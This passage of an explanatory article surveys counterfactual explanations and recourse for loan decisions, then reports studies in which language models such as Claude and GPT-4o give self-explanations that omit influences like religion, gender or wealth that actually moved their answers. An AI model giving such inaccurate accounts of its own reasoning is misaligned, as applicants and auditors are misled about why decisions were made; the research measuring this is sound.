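"Smallest" can also mean the fewest factors, which excludes the pair of delinquency and inquiries because it has two. With a weighted distance, the same pair could be the smallest change. If correcting either utilisation or history adds 5 units to the distance, and correcting delinquency and inquiries adds 2 each, the pair is closest, at 4.

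A lender that reports only "lower utilisation would have led to approval" is telling the truth, but the applicant doesn't learn that clearing the delinquency and inquiries would also have worked, or that the model uses those factors at all. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a more serious omission. A 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 is refused a loan. One record that would have been approved has an income of €28,000 and belongs to a man. Another has an income of €26,000, a permanent job and an age of 31. The man's record changes two factors and the other changes three. But when every factor is put on the same scale, the other record is slightly closer to the woman's by Euclidean distance (1.025 against 1.044), so a lender that reports only the closest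 record would not mention gender.

Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. They recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, partly because the closest one may require a change the person cannot make.

### Few changes, realistic records and varied options

Later researchers added other requirements besides validity and closeness. A counterfactual should be sparse, meaning that it changes few factors, and the changed record should resemble a real person's. If someone gets several counterfactuals, the differences between them should be large enough to offer a choice.

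Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, a method that searches for a whole set of counterfactuals at once. For k counterfactuals, it minimises

average miss + 0.5 × average distance from the person's record − diversity

The three parts work as follows.

- **Miss.** The squared penalty treats overshooting as an error too. If the target is a 100% probability of approval, it pushes the record much further than the decision requires. DiCE uses a penalty that falls to zero once the model gives approval a probability of about 73%.
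- **Distance.** For numerical factors, DiCE uses absolute changes divided by the MAD. A factor with categories, such as type of housing, counts as 1 if it changes and 0 if it doesn't.
- **Diversity.** This is the determinant of a table of similarities between the counterfactuals, where two records at distance t have a similarity of 1/(1 + t). For two counterfactuals it equals 1 − 1/(1 + t)². Identical ones score 0, and the score is 0.75 at a distance of 1 and about 0.94 at a distance of 3.

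DiCE starts from random records and adjusts them together for up to 5,000 steps. It then tries to reduce the number of factors changed in each record by restoring numerical factors that changed only slightly to the person's own values, one at a time, as long as the decision stays favourable. The user can limit a factor's range or keep it fixed.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets, including loans from LendingClub. Nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when ten were requested, while methods without a diversity term returned more duplicates or failures as the number requested rose. On LendingClub's numerical factors, DiCE's sets were up to eleven times as diverse, but they were also further from the original record. Applicants therefore get more options, but those options require larger changes.

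Mothilal and colleagues then estimated how much a reader could learn about the model from such a set. Their simulated reader predicts approval for any record closer to a counterfactual than to the original. With at most ten counterfactuals, the simulated reader imitated the model near the original record about as well as LIME, which used 5,000 altered copies. Real readers may not generalise this way, and Mothilal and colleagues say experiments with people are still needed.

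DiCE generated some odd counterfactuals. In some, people moved into a higher income bracket by getting married, because married people in the data earned more. In another, from a model that decides on bail, a defendant would have got bail if they had been white. A user can forbid changes to race, but the counterfactuals will then no longer show that the model responds to it.

### Proving that no smaller change exists

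DiCE needs a differentiable model, and it cannot rule out that it missed a closer counterfactual. Ruling this out is easy for linear models and hard for deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). In a points formula without interactions, one can rank the numerical factors by how many points each removes per unit of distance, change the top one as far as it can go, then move to the next.

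Ensembles of decision trees matter in lending because they are among the most accurate models for tabular data. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) gave an exact method for finding the smallest change that alters their decisions, and *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) introduced a faster one. The faster method uses the fact that each split in a tree depends only on which side of a threshold a value falls. If a model's trees split income only at £20,000, £32,000 and £45,000, incomes of £33,000 and £44,000 give the same output if nothing else changes. The method therefore needs to consider only four income intervals. An applicant who earns £30,000 reaches the next interval by earning just over £32,000.

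The method of Khouna and colleagues turns the search into a puzzle with strict rules:

1. Each factor must fall in exactly one interval, and moving to another interval has a cost.
2. Each tree must end in exactly one leaf, the end point that matches the chosen intervals and holds that tree's score.
3. The leaf scores must add up to the desired decision.

A general-purpose solver then searches for the smallest change. It discards whole groups of combinations that break a rule or require too large a change, until it can prove that no change smaller than the one it has found would work. For forests of 100 trees, this typically took between 1.4 and 11.6 seconds, depending on the dataset.

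Khouna and colleagues report that approximate searches regularly recommend changes more than ten times as large as necessary. The same software can also recommend nearly the smallest change to one applicant and a far more burdensome one to another.

The smallest change may still lead to an unrealistic record. To prevent this, Khouna and colleagues follow Parmentier and Vidal in adding an isolation forest, a set of random trees that detects unusual records by how few splits are needed to isolate them. Without it, 68% and 70% of the smallest counterfactuals counted as realistic on two credit datasets, with a range of 18% to 96% across all ten datasets. With it, all of them counted as realistic, but only because the same forest was used both to constrain the search and to assess realism. The search with the forest took about 12 or 13 seconds on the credit datasets.

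### Properties that cannot hold together

No algorithm can satisfy every reasonable demand on counterfactual explanations, because some of these demands contradict each other. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* examines nine properties and proves that seven combinations of them are impossible for any method that must work on every model and record.

One set of three modest-sounding requirements is impossible to meet in full. Every decision should have an explanation. The explanation should name only values that differ from those in the record, since repeating an existing value doesn't show anyone what to change. Any record with those new values should get a different decision from the original, whatever else it contains.

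The approved applicant who scores 4 has a short history and high utilisation but neither of the other problems. If this applicant asks what would have led to a refusal, "a delinquency" is a good answer, because it would raise the score to 7. But many people with a delinquency get loans. A refusal is certain only if the record also shows a short history and high utilisation, which this applicant already has. No list of values that would be new for this applicant can guarantee a refusal for everyone who has them.

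According to the paper, nearly all existing methods give up that general guarantee. They ensure only that the change works for this person if the rest of the record stays the same.

Another approach is to name values in the record that would change the decision if they were replaced, whatever the new values are. These explanations are short because they don't have to list the alternatives, but some decisions have no such explanation. In the paper's example, a program chooses an outing based on the weather and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, with a friend who likes reading, it picks the cinema. Hot weather would change the choice to the beach, but mild weather would not change it. A preference for skiing would change it to the mountains, but a preference for climbing would not. Even changing both values can leave the choice the same, since the program also picks the cinema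 for a skier in mild weather.

A lender might also want to give the same explanation to everyone with the same decision. The loan model's three refusals can share one, because correcting utilisation reverses them all. Approvals can't share an explanation that names new values, because every value of every factor already appears in some approved record.

### When a valid change misrepresents the model

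Mothilal and colleagues describe counterfactuals as always truthful about the model, because each one reports an actual output. But the output for one changed record may not hold for similar records, as with the income of £45,000, and it can even suggest the wrong direction. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant with a card balance of £4,400. It would also refuse the same record with any other balance above £3,000, except for a narrow range from £4,310 to £4,312 that it happens to approve. The nearest approved record has a balance of £4,312. This counterfactual is valid and minimal, but an applicant who concludes that a lower balance helps, and pays it down to £4,200, will be refused again.

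Computer scientists know this kind of result from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. A few invisible changes to a photograph can make an image classifier misidentify the object in it. Wachter and colleagues call such an alteration "a counterfactual by a different name", since finding either one means searching for the smallest change that flips the output. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identified conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent, and derived limits on how much their results can differ.

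Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations have different aims, though. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review, notes that an attacker usually wants a change nobody will notice, which often means altering many pixels slightly, while an explanation should alter few factors. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two differ in their relation to the true label and in how much distance from the original input each allows. The true label is little help in lending, because nobody can observe whether an imaginary applicant with a balance of £4,312 would have repaid.

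Requiring realistic records removes some of these flips, but it can also hide what the model has learned. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) compares three methods of turning a handwritten 9 into a 7 for the same image classifier. The classifier labelled all three results as 7s with high confidence. The method of Wachter and colleagues produced an image that still looked like the 9, and another method produced something like an adversarial example. Only the third result looked much like a 7, and that method used a separate model trained to generate realistic digits. The convincing shape may therefore have come from that model rather than the classifier.

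Altmeyer and colleagues propose a stricter definition of "faithful" for counterfactuals, under which the changed record should resemble records that are typical of the desired outcome under the model. To generate typical records, they start from random inputs and repeatedly adjust them, with some added noise, to raise the model's output for that outcome. They measure a counterfactual's unfaithfulness by its average distance from these generated records, and its implausibility by its average distance from real records with that outcome. Their method, ECCCo, adds two penalties to the usual search, one for records that are untypical under the model and one for records with uncertain predictions.

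"Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals" compares ECCCo with Wachter and colleagues' method on California housing data, using ordinary neural networks and networks also trained to generate realistic records.

| Networks | Search method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
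| Also trained to generate records | Wachter and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Also trained to generate records | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For the ordinary networks, ECCCo's counterfactuals were more faithful in this sense but less realistic. Altmeyer and colleagues treat that as useful information about a model that never learned what real records look like. The comparison somewhat favours ECCCo, because the method penalises nearly the same thing that the unfaithfulness measure measures. ECCCo's counterfactuals also tend to be further from the person's record. The unfaithfulness measure requires a model with gradients, so it cannot assess the tree ensembles that Khouna and colleagues study.

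In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) edit an image by moving it along directions that another network has learned, many of which correspond to something visible, rather than searching pixel by pixel. They then check whether the edit changes the real classifier's decision. The method showed that a classifier distinguishing freight cars from passenger cars relied on whether the photograph was taken looking straight down a railway track.

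In *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, Bechtoldt and Bender (2026) study models that classify molecules and other networks of connected parts. They argue that requiring a counterfactual to be realistic is not enough, because a model's output can have chance irregularities even among realistic inputs, and a search for the smallest change is likely to find them. They therefore also require that most realistic inputs close to the counterfactual get the new decision.

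In the loan model, if the applicant corrects utilisation, the approval survives a change to any one of the other three factors. Correcting delinquency and inquiries instead lowers the score further, to 4, but a single new problem of either kind brings back the refusal. Both counterfactuals are valid, but the first is more secure despite its worse score. The chance gap in card balances would fail the test.

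Checking every neighbour is rarely possible, so Bechtoldt and Bender instead train a second model independently to imitate the first and count how many of the flips also work on it. If a method flips the decision for 80 of 100 records and 60 of those flips also work on the second model, its non-adversarial rate is 75%. They also report the share of all records with a flip that works on both models, here 60%, because a method that succeeds only on easy cases could still have a high non-adversarial rate.

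If a change flips the decision on both the lender's model and the copy, it probably reflects a pattern in the lender's model rather than a quirk of its weights. A change that works only on the lender's model would still get the applicant the loan today, but it is weak evidence of what the lender generally rewards.

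## Whether the person can act on the explanation

To get a different decision, an applicant has to do something that changes their record, which takes time and may affect other parts of the record, and then apply again to a lender that may have updated its model. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering factors they can act on, such as income but not age.

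### Searching only among possible changes

Ustun and colleagues restrict the search for the smallest change. For a record x, they look for the action a that solves

min cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

A(x) is the set of changes open to this person. In this set, age can't change, education can only go up, and someone with five credit cards can cut down to three but not to half a card. A solver then returns the least demanding action that would change the decision, or proves that none exists. A search like that of Wachter and colleagues can find nothing even when a workable change exists. The solver's proof covers only linear models, such as a points formula without interactions.

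Although the loan model has an interaction, it is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the refused applicant can't soon change the short history or the delinquency. Lowering utilisation would still bring the score to 5.5, which is enough for approval. If the applicant also has no money to pay down the card, the best score they can reach is 7, by letting the recent inquiries lapse. This applicant has no recourse, even though 13 of the 16 possible records lead to approval.

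Ustun and colleagues measure how hard recourse is by the largest percentile shift, relative to the population, that an action requires in any factor. If the easiest action that would change the decision scores 0.25, every such action moves some factor by at least 25 percentile points.

They found that routine choices in building a model can substantially change this cost. Using data on 30,000 credit card customers, they trained several models with different penalties for using many factors. Raising the penalty hardly affected accuracy, but it nearly doubled the median cost of recourse, from 0.20 to 0.39, and left some people with no recourse. The obstacle was a factor that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted, which nobody can undo. A lender could instead use a factor that records only recent defaults.

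In another dataset, they left everyone under 35 out of the training data to imitate how young people without credit histories are missing from lenders' records. The median cost for refused young adults was 0.66, compared with 0.14 when the training data included them. Both models approved the same share of applicants. An audit of accuracy alone could miss such differences.

### Setting a factor and taking an action

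This search assumes that a person can change one factor without changing the others. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) shows how this assumption fails when factors affect each other. In its example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, which comes to $200,000 under this formula. If only one of these changes, the applicant needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

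But suppose people save 30% of their salary. Karimi and colleagues then calculate the effect of a raise in three steps.

1. Work out what is particular to this applicant. Savings of 30% explain $22,500 of the balance, so the other $2,500 has some other source.
2. Apply the action, which here raises the salary to $85,000.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on it. The balance becomes $25,500 plus the same $2,500, or $28,000.

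The new total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. Karimi and colleagues take such effects into account when they search for the action that requires the least effort. They also separate factors that nobody can change, such as race, from factors a person can change only indirectly, such as a credit score.

For 50 refused applicants in a German credit dataset, advice that ignored side effects took 39% more effort to follow on average with one kind of model and 65% more with another. Karimi and colleagues had already proved that their method, which accounts for side effects, never gives advice that takes more effort if its causal assumptions are right, so the direction of this result was certain in advance. The size of the difference depends on causal equations that they estimated by fitting straight lines to the data.

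Side effects can also work against the applicant. Suppose someone with a delinquency, a short history and high utilisation but no recent inquiries scores 7 in the loan model and is refused. Setting utilisation to the reference value lowers the score to 3. The applicant could lower utilisation by opening a new card, which raises the total credit limit, but the card company's check adds an inquiry, so the score falls only to 5.5. That is low enough for approval at a cutoff of 6, but at a cutoff of 5 the lender would refuse the applicant, even though it would approve the same record with only utilisation corrected.

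A lender that wants to foresee this needs to know how its factors affect each other, which Wachter and colleagues' explanations do not require. It also has to guess what else will happen to the applicant. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, object that existing methods treat the returning applicant as the same person in the same circumstances. In the savings example, the applicant may have spent the extra $2,500 on a car repair. Plečko and colleagues let unobserved circumstances partly change between the two decisions, and they develop ways to learn the effects of recourse from records of the same person before and after acting.

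### What the lender does not know about the applicant

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* identifies four assumptions behind advice about which factors to change. The first is that changing a factor corresponds to a clear action. The second is that changes in different factors can be compared using the data alone. The third is that the factors matter only for the decision at hand. The fourth is that the model stays the same, responds to each factor in a consistent direction, and produces only yes-or-no decisions.

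Percentiles and distances based on the spread of the data are both weak at comparing changes in different factors. In one lender's data, $5,000 of income might count the same as a year in the same job, while in a competitor's it might take $10,000. The two lenders could then give the same person different advice, and neither figure reflects which change that person would find easier. For example, if someone could win approval either by getting a raise that takes six months of gruelling work or by staying in the job for six more months, it would be more sensible to wait.

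Advice can also conflict with a person's other plans. Someone about to change jobs for better health insurance is unlikely to stay just because a lender values long employment. If the lender says only that a higher income would help, the applicant may take a better-paid job and be refused again because they have not been in it long enough, a factor the lender never mentioned. Ustun and colleagues suggest listing the factors that must not change, or recommending a larger change to leave a margin.

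In some models, two to four years in a job helps an applicant but five counts against them, so an applicant can stay too long. A loan can also be approved at a high interest rate, and advice on how to get such a loan is of little use to a careful borrower who would accept only a cheap one.

A lender could tailor its advice better if it knew about an applicant's health, family and plans, but collecting all that would invade the applicant's privacy. It could instead let applicants state their preferences. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways to do this in a fictional lending task. One interface guided people towards a plan by asking about their preferences, and the other let them explore alternatives freely. The results suggest that people may find the guided version more efficient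 but feel less free to explore "what-if" scenarios. Because the loans were fictional, the study could not show whether people would be able to carry out the plans they chose.

### When the lender changes its model

Suppose the original applicant lowers utilisation, as advised, and reaches 5.5. If the lender has meanwhile tightened its cutoff from 6 to 5, it will refuse the applicant again. Clearing the delinquency and inquiries would have brought the score to 4, which passes. Clearing them protects the applicant less than lowering utilisation does if a new problem appears in their record, but more if the lender becomes stricter.

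In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020), Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju measured how often advice fails after a lender retrains its model. They trained a model, generated advice for the people it refused, and trained a second model with the same settings on newer or corrected data. They then changed those people's records to follow the advice and counted how many the second model refused. The table gives the failure rates for a German credit dataset and its corrected version. The last column shows results for the causal method from *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020).

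| Type of model | Wachter and colleagues | Ustun and colleagues | Causal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3.9% | 7.8% | 0% |
| Random forest | 36.8% | 35% | 96.1% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 23.7% | 8% | 12.5% |

No method was reliable with every model, and a model's accuracy did not indicate whether its counterfactuals would fail. In bail records from 1978 and 1980, 98% of the counterfactuals for logistic regression failed, though both models were at least 94% accurate. Fewer than 1% failed for gradient-boosted trees.

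Rawal and colleagues also proved, under simplified assumptions about how the decision boundary moves, that recourse that requires smaller changes is more likely to fail. A search for the smallest change stops just past the boundary, where a slight shift in the boundary can undo the approval.

Researchers responded by designing advice that would still work after such shifts. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced ROAR, which looks for a change that still works after the worst shift in the model within set limits. RobX runs the current model on many slightly altered copies of a recommended record. If the approvals look unstable across these copies, it moves the recommendation towards a real record that passes the same test.

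In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) tested six robust methods and two ordinary ones against the same eight kinds of model change, including retraining from a new random start and training on resampled data. On a dataset of home-equity credit applications, counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method stayed valid 52.1% of the time. The strictest version of RobX achieved 100%, but its counterfactuals required changes about three times as large (an average distance of 1.367 against 0.435). A less strict version was just as robust, with an average distance of 0.959.

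Nearly half of the ordinary counterfactuals failed, even though the most disruptive kind of update changed only about 5% of decisions on ordinary records across the study's four datasets.

Robust counterfactuals do not always require a larger change. A method called APΔS kept 94.7% of its counterfactuals valid on the credit data at a distance of only 0.363. But it was built for small changes to a network's weights. On breast cancer data, its counterfactuals stayed valid 94% of the time after such changes but only 11% of the time after retraining from a new random start. A lender that advertises robust advice should therefore say which model updates it has tested.

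These failure rates come from running records with the recommended changes through new models. Neither Rawal and colleagues nor Kostrzewa and Zięba followed people who acted on the advice, so the rates are calculated as if everyone reached the recommended values and nothing else in their records changed.

Larger changes put the burden of a lender's updates on the applicant. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) proposes sharing that burden by using model multiplicity, the existence of many models that perform about equally well. For instance, a lender with several equally accurate updates might choose the one that still approves people who followed its earlier advice.

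### A better score or a lower risk

Even advice that would get a person's loan approved may leave them no more likely to repay it. Ustun and colleagues give a list of changes that would win approval for a 28-year-old applicant, and one of them is to go from having no payments 60 to 89 days late to having one. The model would approve the applicant after these changes, but no lender would want anyone to make them.

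König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, argue that recourse should aim at improvement, a change in the outcome that the model is trying to predict. They imagine a hospital that screens visitors for Covid by their symptoms. Cough drops could get an infected visitor past the screening without making anyone safer, while vaccination lowers the real risk. Their method looks for the cheapest action a that satisfies

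P(good outcome after a, given x) ≥ γ

where γ is the required confidence. If the lender's predictions remain accurate after people act, the chance of approval is at least (γ − t)/(1 − t), where t is the predicted probability of a good outcome that the lender requires. With γ at 0.95 and t at 0.5, that is 90%.

In simulations where people could easily raise their score without improving, ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse led to almost no improvement. When the task was to predict programming skill, both recommended only cosmetic changes to a profile on the code-sharing site GitHub, such as adding commits (recorded changes to code). The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or work experience. That takes much more effort, but the resulting approvals hardly changed when König and colleagues refitted the model.

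Cosmetic advice is also likely to fail because people follow it. If thousands of applicants pad their GitHub profiles, activity there stops indicating skill, and the next model will give it less weight. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, simulated this with college admissions data. After they refitted the model on data that included people who had followed the advice, acceptance among those people fell by nearly 80% for ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse. It did not fall for improvement-focused recourse. The simulation made the cosmetic change easier, so it doesn't show how often gaming is attractive in practice.

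Advice that makes people better qualified can also fail to get them accepted. In another example from the 2025 paper, a company rejects only people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity, and it advises them to get a degree. The degree helps, but only 18% of the people who follow the advice become qualified, because most of them lack the ability to work independently, which the company cannot observe. Before the advice, 55% of degree holders were qualified. Once the people who followed it make up a fifth of the new data, that share falls to 43%, and a company that requires at least an even chance of being qualified would then reject every degree holder. König and colleagues can rule this out only with further assumptions, or if the model ignores effects of skill, such as GitHub activity, and ignoring them may make the model less accurate.

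*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) designs the model and the advice together, and reports that this reduces the incentive for gaming and improves predictions. The approach still requires causal knowledge, which König and colleagues concede is rarely available in practice. For example, a lender would have to know whether paying down a credit card makes a borrower less likely to default or only lowers their predicted risk.

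The case for requiring improvement is strongest for applicants who are likely to default, since a loan they cannot repay would harm them too. It is weaker for reliable borrowers whom the model has misjudged because of a misleading record. They have nothing to improve, and the fairest advice may be the easiest change that alters the model's decision. For people who want to dispute a decision, the 2022 paper recommends showing additional counterfactuals that reveal what the model relied on, including factors that do not cause the outcome.

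### Whether a lender could promise to honour its advice

Wachter and colleagues argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, according to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. An applicant who made the recommended changes would get the loan even if the lender had since changed its model. This would protect the applicant who reached 5.5 before the cutoff fell to 5. It also seems fair, because the lender decides when to update its model and the applicant has already made the effort to follow the advice.

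A promise of approval doesn't help an applicant who can't make the required change, and the side effects of applicants' actions make its terms hard to write. If the lender promises approval for lower credit utilisation "with the rest of the record unchanged", an applicant who lowers it by opening a new card breaks the condition, because the new card adds an inquiry. If the lender promises approval whatever else happens, it must lend to someone who paid down their card and then lost their job. The promise would also have to state an interest rate, or the lender could keep it by offering a loan the applicant would never accept.

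König and colleagues' deeper objection, in the 2022 paper, is that a guarantee is "a binding commitment to misclassification" when the advice does not bring real improvement. The lender would have to approve people it expects to default, possibly in large numbers if the advice became widely known. It could limit its losses by setting an expiry date on the guarantee, or by promising approval only for actions that it has good evidence will lower the risk. Lenders might also protect themselves by recommending larger changes from the start, so the guarantee would require more effort from applicants.

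## Language models that decide and explain themselves

A lender can promise a result only if it knows how its model will respond to a changed record. This is harder to know when the model is a language model, a system trained to produce text. It reads the application as ordinary prose, so it has no fixed list of factors, and it can answer the same application differently on different runs. It can also write out reasons for its answer. This self-explanation takes almost no extra work to produce and reads much like a letter from a loan officer. But the model writes it without being run on altered records, as it would be to compute Shapley values or search for counterfactuals, so the explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

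In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the sentence changed the decision, the explanations cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, the model rejected one version, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion, and because debt is a legitimate consideration in lending, someone who read only one of them would have had no reason to suspect bias.

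Arcuschin and colleagues looked for such influences by having another language model suggest factors that might matter, then editing the inputs to strengthen or remove each one. They tested seven models on loans, hiring and university admissions. In the hiring task, each hidden influence changed the chance of an interview by about 3 to 5 percentage points. One model, for example, was 4 points more likely to interview candidates with better Spanish. That preference may be legitimate, since some jobs need Spanish, but the explanations should have mentioned it.

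Researchers have known about the problem since at least 2023, when Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, planted influences in questions, such as a suggested answer, and found that models' explanations could hide them. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova and colleagues edited individual words in the input and examined the model's explanation for the edited version. That explanation may not reveal whether the model's explanation for the original question was faithful.

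### Editing one concept at a time

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) developed a more general test in *Walk the Talk?*. In their leading example, they asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man, highly intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and solved problems well. In 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. They then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. If gender had made no difference, the model would still have usually chosen Candidate B. Instead, it chose Candidate A, now the woman, 70% of the time.

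The explanations for the original question cited the candidates' traits and skills in 85% of trials and their ages in 62%. No explanation for either version cited gender. One explanation cited the woman's problem-solving skills when she was 26, and another cited her experience of life and work when she was 54.

The full test makes this comparison for every concept in a question. A concept is a piece of information, such as the candidates' ages, and has the same role as a factor in a credit record.

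1. A second language model lists the concepts and writes versions of the question that change or remove one concept at a time.
2. The model under test answers the original and each edited version many times (50 in the main experiments).
3. A concept's causal effect is the difference between the answers to the original and to the edited versions, averaged over the edits of that concept.
4. A concept's citation rate is the share of explanations, for the original and the edited versions, that imply it influenced the answer.
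5. Causal concept faithfulness is the correlation between the causal effects and the citation rates.

The score runs from −1 to 1. It is high when a model cites the concepts that moved its answers and omits the ones that did not. For the difference in step 3, Matton and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

effect = Σ q(y) × ln(q(y) / p(y))

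Here p(y) is the share of trials in which the model gave answer y to the original question, and q(y) is the share for the edited one. For the gender swap, the effect is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. It would be 0 if the swap had not changed these shares. Gender had a substantial effect on the model's answers, but its explanations never cited gender.

Another question describes two volunteers at a bake sale, a low-income man who is asking for help with the measurements and a rich man who is double-checking the oven temperature. The model has to choose which of them is generally incompetent or answer that this can't be determined.

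| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| How wealthy each man was | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | | −0.34 | |

GPT-4o always cited the men's tasks, which hardly affected its answers, and never cited their wealth, which strongly affected the answers. The plain correlation across its three pairs of numbers is −0.5. The reported score is less negative because Matton and colleagues pool information across questions to make up for small samples.

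GPT-3.5's score of 0.72 is harder to accept, because its explanations mentioned wealth 2% of the time even though wealth mattered nearly as much as the tasks did. A correlation over three concepts can look reasonable despite such an omission, so an auditor needs the list of effects as well as the score.

Both GPT models often answered that they could not tell, and gave the ambiguity of the question as their reason. But when Matton and colleagues removed the mention of the men's wealth, both models frequently picked the man asking for help, although the question was no clearer. The mention of wealth had evidently made them less likely to choose, probably because developers train models to avoid harmful answers about social groups.

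GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 on 30 questions about social bias, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, with intervals so wide that the ranking is uncertain. Scores on 30 medical exam questions were lower, between 0.30 and 0.50. In one of those questions, a young woman with signs of an eating disorder has collapsed at cheerleading practice. Claude's explanations always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07, but never her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect, 0.32.

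The test edits one concept at a time, so it can miss two concepts that would each produce the answer alone, just as correcting one factor at a time can. A model that correctly cites both then gets no credit. The test also depends on the second language model to write clean edits, and Matton and colleagues found that it sometimes made mistakes.

### Asking a model for its own counterfactual

An applicant could also ask the model directly what would have changed its decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, could answer such a question about themselves.

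The researchers chose tasks small enough to map completely. In one, the model predicts from someone's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000. The researchers asked each model about all 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 levels of education, which revealed its whole decision boundary and the smallest change that would flip each prediction. Tasks on house prices and heart disease used four factors each. The researchers then asked the model to alter each record so that its prediction would be the opposite, and checked the altered record in a fresh conversation, where the earlier answer could not influence the new one.

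When asked for any counterfactual, the models nearly always gave a valid one, but it usually changed far more than necessary. All of o3's counterfactuals were valid, yet on the heart disease task they exceeded the smallest sufficient change by an average of half the greatest possible distance between two records. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, 46% of its answers were the largest house the task allowed, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. A refused borrower who got this kind of answer might learn that a salary of a million pounds would have been enough, but not how much less would have sufficed.

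When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models overcorrected. Average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36% because most edits were now too small to cross the decision boundary. Across all models and tasks, only 14.9% of the answers were a smallest valid change, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. Edits that are too small are more dangerous for an applicant than edits that are too large, because someone who follows the advice exactly will often be refused again.

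The models' counterfactuals seem to fail because the models did not try to predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 70B, an openly available model, and found that it treated the boundary as belonging to some other model. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. A shifting boundary can be ruled out as the cause, because when the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. Poor arithmetic can also be ruled out, because the models that reason step by step could compare distances almost perfectly.

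Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a similar problem in medicine. They asked six models to make a small, realistic change to an exam case that would make a specific different answer correct, and 228 of 900 attempts succeeded. In one successful attempt, the model doubled a patient's weight, which doubled the correct dose of a drug, while in a failed one, the model changed a man with bowel disease into a woman, which didn't affect the correct answer. The best model, MedGemma 27B, answered 87.1% of the exam questions correctly but succeeded in only 63.3% of its attempts. These figures are rough, because language models judged which changes were realistic, and some of the target answers may have been impossible to reach with a small change.

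*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests not only validity and minimality but also whether the model edits the same words that people marked as evidence. This last criterion is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness, since a model may rely on words that no person would have marked.

### Whether an explanation helps someone predict the model

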